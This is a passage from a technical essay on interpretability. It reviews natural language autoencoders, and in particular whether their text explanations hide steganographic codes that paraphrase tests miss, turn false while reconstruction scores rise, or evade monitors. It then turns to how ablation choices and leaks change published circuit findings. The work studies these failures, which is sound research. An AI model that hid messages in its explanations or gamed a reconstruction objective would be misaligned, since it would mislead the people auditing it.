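The text bottleneck from the first section, in which one model describes an activation and a second rebuilds it, is a natural language autoencoder. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make both models, the *verbalizer* and the *reconstructor*, from copies of the language model they want to study. A training step works like this:

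1. Run the original model on some text, take the residual-stream activation at one token and one layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert this activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, called the explanation.
3. Give the explanation, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study. A learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original.
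4. Measure the squared distance between the estimate and the original. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour texts that give a small distance.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor brings this down to 0.15, the FVE is $1-0.15/0.5=0.7$.

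Training was unstable when both models began as plain copies, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of the snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce this guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its initial style.

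### Rewording the explanation

The objective rewards only reconstruction, so the text doesn't have to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The reconstructor was evidently getting information from text that no person could read. The fluent explanations of later runs could contain a milder version of this, with word choice or the order of points acting as a code.

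Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting the explanations and running the reconstructor again. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop didn't grow over training. They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, the practice of hiding a message in innocent-looking text.

A paraphrase is an ablation of the wording. Let $z$ be the explanation, $m$ its meaning, and $z'$ a new text that someone writes from the meaning alone. By the data processing inequality,

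$$I(h;z')\le I(h;m)$$

so anything the reconstructor still recovers about $h$ must have come through the meaning. A real paraphraser works from the original text, though, and may copy its names, numbers, unusual words and order. Using several edits helps, because shuffling removes the order and translation replaces most of the words.

Two other edits lowered the FVE substantially. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The drop may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both edits remove content as well as wording, and losing content should make reconstruction worse.

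That is a fair reading of the summaries, but the coherence result is harder to interpret. Claims that contradict each other can't all be true, yet the reconstructor does better with them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suggests how this might happen. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offers three incompatible names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two resemble the right one, and together they may indicate roughly where the activation lies. A person who believed the explanation would learn three false names, while the reconstructor could extract something true. Removing the same amount of text from elsewhere in the explanation would show whether the contradictory claims help more than other text of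 equal length.

A small drop in FVE is also weaker evidence against a hidden message than it seems, because FVE measures variance and a short message may account for very little of it. Suppose one direction in the activation encodes a single yes-or-no fact and supplies 0.2% of the variance. If the verbalizer conveys this fact only through its choice of an adjective, a paraphrase destroys the signal and lowers the FVE from 0.700 to 0.698. The test therefore can't rule out a code for one fact, although it is good at ruling out a code that accounts for most of the FVE.

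The score can even stay the same when an edit removes real information. Lek and colleagues show this with activations of length 1. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a given text, the best possible reconstruction has an expected squared error of

$$2-2\|\mu\|$$

If four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down, their average is zero and the error is 2. The correct explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, which is one bit of information. But right and left also average to zero, so deleting the word would leave the error at 2.

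### Removing or reversing one claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims about the input text and check them, then deleted the claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. One false but related claim, about a text on Korean historical records, cited a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. These trends hold on average but are noisy, so deletion is only a weak check on any single claim.

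Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering reflects closeness to the subject rather than truth. True claims tend to be closest to the text, followed by related falsehoods and then unrelated ones. If the reconstructor rewarded truth itself, they say, it shouldn't matter how close a false claim is to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought that the extra value of true claims might reduce false ones over training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

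Deletion also has the weakness of single-component ablation. If the explanation makes the same point twice, deleting either copy changes little. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed claims instead, so that the edited text contains a specific alternative. The method first rescales the similarity between $\hat h$ and $h$ to a score $\tilde r$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. It then measures

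$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with only claim $c$ reversed. A claim counts as *grounded* if the drop exceeds a threshold. If reversing "1889" to "1920" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.80, for example, the date is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05. The edit has to be minimal, because changing more than the intended claim can inflate the result several times over.

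Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, yet only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold, and 4.2% at 0.02. These figures are lower bounds, since a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score changed little under paraphrase and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. This suggests that the score depends mostly on the text's general subject, which any decent paraphrase would keep, and little on the specific facts.

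Many of the specific facts were probably never available to the verbalizer. Linear decoders recovered them from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. The verbalizer writes specific claims anyway, presumably guessing details that suit the subject.

### An autoencoder that starts from falsehoods

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that tests how well an autoencoder can score when its text is false. The researchers used Anthropic's published code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, they used descriptions that Claude had been told to make related to the text but entirely false. They then trained both with the same reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of their claims were plausible, meaning true of the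 input text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims remained implausible, the second autoencoder became almost as good at reconstruction as the first. Training also made the ordinary version less truthful.

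Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of irrelevant text. In another run, the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and within 100 training steps it had disappeared from the explanations. The sentence never changed, so it had zero mutual information with the activation, and it used up space in a text of at most 150 tokens. The same pressure doesn't remove a false claim that varies with the input, because such a claim can be informative.

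The researchers offer two explanations for the high score. The first is that a few true details are enough to produce it. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly. For a text that ended in "wheat", it invented a digression about Japanese pottery but still gave "wheat" as the final word. Earlier work on ordinary explanations found that deleting the last paragraph, which describes the final token, made the reconstruction much worse, while deleting the other two paragraphs together barely affected it. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

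Their second explanation is that the false claims themselves carry information. Claude's false claims may depend on the text in a regular way, which would let the reconstructor learn which claims go with which activations. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers the other model chose.

Only the second explanation involves a hidden message. If the first is right, the useful part of the text can be read directly, and the rest is padding that seems more credible because of the score. The results for the last paragraph support the first explanation, but they come from autoencoders with the usual kind of warm start. Deleting the last paragraph from the false-start explanations would be a more direct test. If the FVE then stayed high, the false claims would have to be carrying the information.

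Lek and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy when they trained autoencoders for three open models. As reconstruction improved, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Because both increased during training, they would correlate even if neither caused the other. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the text before the activation contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Some of those claims could still describe the model's processing correctly, since the judge checked them only against the text.

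But the explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions about the source, giving it either the right explanation or one for a closely related source with a different answer. The right explanation's advantage in the log-probability of the correct answer grew from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats. An increase of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats doubles the probability. So a text can become more useful for prediction while more of its individual claims are false.

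### Codes that paraphrase preserves

Paraphrasing removes a code in the wording but keeps a code in the meaning, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. If a verbalizer mentions a lighthouse whenever the input is a complaint, the reconstructor can learn to treat lighthouses as a sign of complaints. A paraphrase or a French translation will still mention a lighthouse.

Denamganaï proves a general result about such conventions. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any one-to-one relabelling of texts. Relabel everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the relabelling before it does anything else. The new pair gives

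$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

so every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is the score. A person who reads the relabelled text may be completely misled. If $\sigma$ swaps "trademark" and "copyright" throughout, the autoencoder works as well as ever and every explanation about trademarks appears to be about copyright.

The same algebra shows which codes the paraphrase test can catch. With a paraphraser $P$ between the two models, the relabelled pair computes

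$$R\circ\sigma^{-1}\circ P\circ\sigma\circ V$$

If $\sigma$ scrambles letters, $P$ receives gibberish and the reconstruction fails. If $\sigma$ swaps two meanings, $P$ rewords a sentence about copyright, and $\sigma^{-1}$ turns the reworded sentence into one about trademarks. The result is a good paraphrase of the original explanation, so the test can't distinguish the honest convention from the swapped one.

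Zhou and May show that covert channels of this sort exist in written reasoning and that some survive paraphrase.

Dingeto found codes in false claims without instructing any model to create them. The experiments used artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct content of every slot was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. In one run, the code occupied a slot whose content the original model had not yet processed, so the claim there couldn't have described the activation.

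To check whether these codes were private to the pair, Dingeto gave the same explanations to a second reconstructor that had never trained on them. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded slots were grounded, compared with 8% to 23% with the second. True claims stayed grounded. A weaker reconstructor would have lost the true claims too, so the difference points to a private convention.

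Denamganaï ran a related test on two released autoencoders, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, by swapping their reconstructors. For Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor was no worse than Qwen's own at separating true descriptions of a conversation from false ones. Gemma's explanations worked better with Gemma's own reconstructor, at least when the test used the original wording of the true descriptions. So the Gemma pair seems to have developed some private conventions. The test can miss a convention that both reconstructors share, for instance one that both learned from the same kind of warm start.

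### What a reader can recover

A text might contain no private code and still tell a reader little. Denamganaï measured how much a text tells a reader with line-ups. Each line-up contains one short, true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones, which differ from it in one or two claims. A monitor, either a language model or a reconstructor, uses the explanation to rank the accounts. The monitor's score is the share of false accounts it ranks below the true one.

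Monitors can sometimes pick out the true account from its style alone. Denamganaï therefore repeats each test with an explanation from a different conversation, which is a total ablation of the evidence, and reports

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{score with the wrong explanation}}{1-\text{score with the wrong explanation}}$$

If a monitor scores 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.56 with the wrong one, its gain is about 12%, or about an eighth of the distance from 0.56 to a perfect score.

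Matching an explanation to its conversation was fairly easy, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Telling the true account from its altered copies was much harder. A language model that read the explanation gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The reconstructor-based monitors gained about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma, and paraphrasing the true account removed any significant gain. Private conventions can't explain this failure, because even the reconstructors that had trained with the verbalizers did badly.

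In these tests, an explanation can't contain more information about a conversation than the conversation itself does. Denamganaï also tried a question that the transcript doesn't settle, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Runs without the hint showed whether it had. A linear decoder found this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

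Other experiments show that explanations can contain information that is not in the input text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of four models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. They gave copies with different secrets the same prompt, which contained none of the secret words, and applied the original verbalizers unchanged. The explanations named a copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of the token positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only rewrote the prompt would have produced the same words for every copy.

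This is consistent with Denamganaï's results. A secret word may dominate the activations of a model trained intensively on it, whereas the altered accounts differ in small details of a conversation.

### Pointing to a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't verify an explanation even if every word has its ordinary meaning. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. The first says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that it is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first clause identifies the activation, and if the reconstructor needs nothing else, an experimenter can delete the second clause, or replace it with a false account of what the activation does, without changing the reconstruction score.

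The claim deletions described earlier don't test clauses like the second one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, because they could check those, and they explicitly limit their conclusions to such claims. But the explanations matter most to auditors when they describe something the input doesn't reveal, such as a hidden goal.

An edit can test such a clause if the experimenter carries it back into the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation:

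$$h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edit}})-R(z)}{\|R(z_{\text{edit}})-R(z)\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

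A vector made from a text about mice might promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, even though the edit introduced no numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but they doubt that it shows a *belief* about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way.

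They propose making this a routine check. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that clause, and the experimenter should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the experimenter can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

### Paraphrasing during training

More training for reconstruction is unlikely, by itself, to make the explanations honest. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved at first, but scores on two later declined while reconstruction continued to improve. One of these tests was for signs of the method behind a mathematical answer, and the other was about when a book was written. They suggest that the verbalizer may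 drop such information in favour of details that help the reconstructor more.

Rewarding truth directly had some success. For the last 50 training steps, a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute, and the explanations became substantially more accurate. With the reward applied throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check, so it doesn't directly make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

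One proposal for countering codes is to move the paraphrase test into training. A paraphraser would rewrite every explanation before the reconstructor received it, so a signal in the wording would no longer earn any reward. The verbalizer, the reconstructor and the model under study are copies of the same model and may share associations that people don't notice. The paraphrasers would therefore come from unrelated models, preferably several. This should add little computation compared with training two large models.

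This would probably work against codes in wording, for much the same reason that random masks prevent a predictor from learning a code in the choice of pixels. It would leave codes in meaning intact, and might encourage them, because only they would still earn the model a reward. The proposal's optimistic case is that a model would struggle to find a hidden meaning that several unrelated paraphrasers all preserved. This is less reassuring given Dingeto's toy models, whose codes were plain false claims that a careful paraphraser would keep.

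Training with a paraphraser would also weaken paraphrase as a test. An autoencoder that has learned to withstand rewording will pass whether or not its explanations carry a code in their meaning, so the experimenter would need other evidence, such as results from an independent reconstructor or how the original model behaves after an edit.

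## How much do published findings change when the ablation changes?

Published results often change with the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored three published circuits under other reasonable choices.

### Three circuits, scored again

Their main test case was Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task. The score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A score above 100% means the circuit's logits favor the right name by more than the full model's do, and a score below 0% means they favor the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, which they got by replacing the outputs of whole components (nodes) outside the circuit with mean values at the token positions their circuit specified.

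The circuit is a claim about connections, so Miller and colleagues also ablated individual connections (edges). Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Scores rose substantially with edge ablation. When the ablations followed the token positions specified in the circuit, the median was well over 100%, even though that version of the test matches the published hypothesis best. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, although for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, and some combinations of choices took it below 0%.

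A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores on their circuit too. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, so the average partly reflects large errors that cancel.

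The other two circuits moved as well:

- The Docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, it did much better with means than with resampled activations. Restricting it to its specified token positions lowered the score, which suggests that the circuit does significant work at positions its description leaves out.
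- The Sports Players circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With everything ablated to the mean, the model guesses and is right about a third of the time. With resampled activations, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacements always came from a player of a different sport.

The second result is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. It doesn't refute the original study, which was a search for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

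*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Explained variance is a different measure from recovered logit difference, but either percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used.

### One head, or none

A change of replacement value can also make a finding disappear. In a spare-time experiment, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive on any one token. One feature responded strongly to sequences of the form A B … A, where a token has just occurred for the second time. To find out which attention head drove it, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed:

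| Head | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation clearly identifies head 3 as the driver, but mean ablation doesn't identify any head, and its largest effect is an increase from ablating head 2. The researcher trusted the mean-ablation results because a head never outputs exactly zero in normal use.

The means are also a problem because they came from the same test sequences, all of which end in a repeated token. If head 3's output encodes the repetition, its average at the last token does too, and mean ablation would leave the feature active. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts without a repeated name. The zero-ablation result may be an artefact, or the mean-ablation result may come from this leaked signal. Averages from sequences without repetition would help to decide which. The experiment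 covers only one layer of one model.

### A better score for a worse circuit

Researchers mostly use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. If a new ablation moved every score by the same amount, their choices would stay the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether they do. They took published circuits and swapped some of the components for others, keeping the size fixed. For each pair of altered circuits, they determined which one better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, always with resampled activations outside the circuit. They then checked whether the usual score, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, preferred the same one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the worse circuit:

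| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing between circuits by zero ablation would have been no better than chance, and when the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. On the indirect-object task, mean ablation picked the worse circuit more often than zero ablation did, but its mistakes were smaller, averaging 6.3 points against 15.0.

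The comparison favours resampling because resampling also defines which circuit counts as better. Half of the 2,879 errors under resampling were losses of 1 point or less, a small difference on a test of only 100 prompts, and only 333 were losses of 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, 10,607 of 16,234 errors were losses of 5 points or more, which is hard to attribute to noise.

Geng and colleagues think the score misranks circuits because ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored the normal signals to some of the ablated connections. In 96 cases they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but the search had up to 50 attempts per pair, and a ranking of two circuits can flip by chance. The result would be stronger if the same search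 rarely flipped correct rankings.

### Changing everything at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together on the indirect-object task, including the ablation, the altered prompts, the metric and the method of finding a circuit. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers. Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement, at 41.1%, put the behaviour in early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, in late layers.

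These figures overstate how much publishable circuits disagree. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two careful analysts could still write contradictory accounts of it.

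The combination of ablation and altered prompts accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size strongly affects the statement. Fixing the ablation alone lowers the disagreement only from 73.2% to 70.1%, while fixing the metric lowers it to 59.4%. The smaller drop may understate the ablation's influence, because the combination can still vary when only one of its two parts is fixed.

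Sampling noise hardly matters in this grid, since fixing the random choice of prompts leaves the disagreement at 73.1%. It matters more for the exact list of connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the method fixed and drew new datasets from the same prompts. On average, 56% of the connections found in at least one of two resulting circuits were found in both. The two results are compatible because swapping a few connections often leaves a statement about early or late layers unchanged.

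Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings for a Llama model with one billion parameters. Their reported sizes and overlaps imply these connection counts for the Greater-Than task. With one mean per component, the circuit had 28 connections. With activations from altered prompts instead, it had 16, all of them among the 28. With a separate mean for each token position, it had 33, only 14 of them among the 28, and it disagreed with the model about twice as often. When they used altered prompts and combined the scores by their median instead of their sum, the circuit had 10 connections, only 3 of them among the 28, but it matched the model about as often as the first circuit did.

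### Many circuits that pass the same test

More data can reduce sampling noise, but it may not single out one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this in a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers removed every combination of nodes and connections and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

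*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler case. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is $A \text{ OR } B$. A circuit with only A, only B, or both always gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if the experimenter sets B to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only A predicts 0. If $X$ is 1 with probability $p$, this intervention exposes the error with probability $1-p$. The same test on A rules out the circuit with only B, so only the full circuit passes both tests.

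Two different circuits can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

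Mahale tested for this kind of equivalence and didn't find it. Two circuits were both right on a prompt hardly more often than chance would predict from their individual accuracies. The results may differ because the copying study kept the method the same and changed only the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method and kept circuits that barely performed the task.

### Where a fact is, and where an edit works

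Researchers often use causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They add noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", then restore the normal activations at a few layers to see how far the right answer recovers. Causal tracing was used this way to choose which layer to edit in ROME, a method for rewriting facts. Researchers sometimes also check a location by editing the weights there. If the model's answer changes, the location seems confirmed.

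Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing effects with edit success on 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits to that layer should work especially well. At the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

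ROME succeeds almost everywhere, with an average score of 99% at its usual layer, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained, and that was when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, the task most similar to tracing. They conclude that where information passes through the network, which tracing shows, is a different question from where to edit, because an edit at one layer can override information from many others.

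*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) retested an earlier finding about truthfulness. Earlier work had picked out the 16 attention heads, from 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads did much less. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both worked nearly as well as retraining the model's attention outputs in every layer. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were enough on their own. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a concept is located in the edited heads.

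Tracing can still point to roughly the right region on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order. Tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and the best edits were in the same region. The two ranges of layers overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them.

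Location seems to matter much more when the aim is to erase information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on made-up personal data so that training on each group of people could change only that group's assigned 5% of the eligible weights. They therefore knew where the data was without having to find it by ablation. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the data out but mostly missed those weights, and attacks could recover the data. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the right weights, it erased the data and held up well against the attacks. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had suggested a reason: if an edit blocks only the step that reads a fact out, the fact stays in the residual stream and someone may find another way to extract it. Ordinary training may not confine facts to such specific weights, so it is unclear how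 far these results apply to other models.

### A leak, another question or noise

Sampling noise is one possible reason a score changes with the ablation. Noise should shrink with more prompts, and it should appear even when only the prompts change. Many of the close results under resampling fit this description, but the 25-point losses under zero ablation don't.

The two ablations may also measure different things. Miller and colleagues reply along these lines that the ablation partly determines the task, and this explanation fits the tiny compiled transformer from the second section well. Earlier researchers had tested three automated methods on that model, and all three seemed to miss part of the right circuit. The methods used resampled activations, but the "right" circuit was based on zero ablation, so it included a connection that only supplies token positions. Once Miller and colleagues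 removed the mismatch and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The reply works there because the program is known, so we can identify which information the two ablations treat differently and predict how their results will differ. It also applies to the Sports Players circuit, where mean ablation tests whether the circuit can identify the sport without help from the rest of the model, and resampling tests whether it can do so despite evidence for another sport.

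The reply that two ablations answer different questions is less convincing when nobody can state the questions. For example, nothing about the indirect-object task determines whether to average before or after taking percentages. The reply also can't justify a claim about the intact model, such as that it performs a task in its late layers, if the claim holds under only one ablation.

The cause may also be a leak, though whether a surviving signal counts as a leak depends on the claim being tested. If head 3 in Gemma signals repetition and mean ablation preserves that signal, the result is misleading for someone asking what activates the feature, but correct for someone asking only what makes the feature vary between sequences that all contain a repetition.

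### Why researchers miss leaks

In the usual test of a circuit, a leak tends to raise the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured one such leak. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections, though the indirect-object circuit scored higher without the extra ones. Researchers have less reason to look for a mistake when the score is high than when it is low. When the experiment removes a single component, a leak produces a null result instead, and researchers may move on to the next component.

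Readers can't easily tell how much a finding depends on the ablation, because the relevant choices often look like technical details. A paper may report that a circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference without explaining how that figure depends on the choice of nodes, positions and order of averaging. Alternatives may also get little use. Mahale found that one of the seven search objectives documented in a public circuit-discovery library crashed on the library's own standard task.

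Researchers can also stop testing too early once they have a plausible explanation. The researcher who studied Gemma had half written up head 3 as a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation. In the truthfulness experiment, even a sensible control supported the wrong conclusion. The chosen heads clearly outperformed random ones until Wang and Veitch found better edits.

The findings most likely to change with the ablation are exact percentages, complete lists of connections, and claims that a behaviour is located in one place because an edit there worked. Choices between circuits with similar scores can also change easily. Broad rankings of components are more reliable, since Li and Janson found that most replacement values produce fairly similar orders. Connections that researchers keep finding when they repeat the search on different inputs are also more reliable. Findings that predict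 something new about the unablated model are probably the least likely to change. For example, Gao and colleagues used their circuit for nested lists to correctly predict that very long lists would confuse the full model.

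## Which controls expose a leaking ablation?

A finding that changes with the choice of ablation may rest on a leak, but the change doesn't show which signal got through or how. More specific controls can test for particular kinds of leak. A sensible first control doesn't require running the model under study.

### Guessing the answer from the mask

An ablation adds only a mask and replacement values to an experiment. To check whether either contains the answer, a researcher can train a new classifier on these alone and test it on inputs it hasn't seen. Rong and colleagues did this with the masks from image attribution methods. It helps to train separate classifiers to predict the true label and the original model's output, because a mask can encode either.

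Suppose the classifier sees only masks and gets 68% of 1,000 test items right, with two equally common classes. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\cdot 0.5/1000}\approx 1.6$ points, so a score of 68% is more than 11 standard errors above chance. Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into bits. *An Extension of Fano's Inequality* (2020) gives it in a form that, for a class $C$, a mask $M$, an error rate $P_e$ and $K$ classes, reads

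$$H(C\mid M)\;\le\; H(e) + P_e\log_2(K-1)$$

where $e$ records whether the guess was wrong. Someone who has the guess still needs to know whether it is wrong and, if so, which of the other $K-1$ classes is right, and the two terms on the right cover these two uncertainties. With two classes the second term is zero, so

$$I(C;M)\;\ge\; 1-H(e) = 1+0.68\log_2 0.68+0.32\log_2 0.32\approx 0.096 \text{ bits}$$

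The inequality applies to the classifier's true accuracy, which a sample of 1,000 only estimates. At 65.1%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the minimum falls to 0.067 bits.

For $n$ equally common classes and an accuracy of $\alpha$, *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017) derives the matching minimum:

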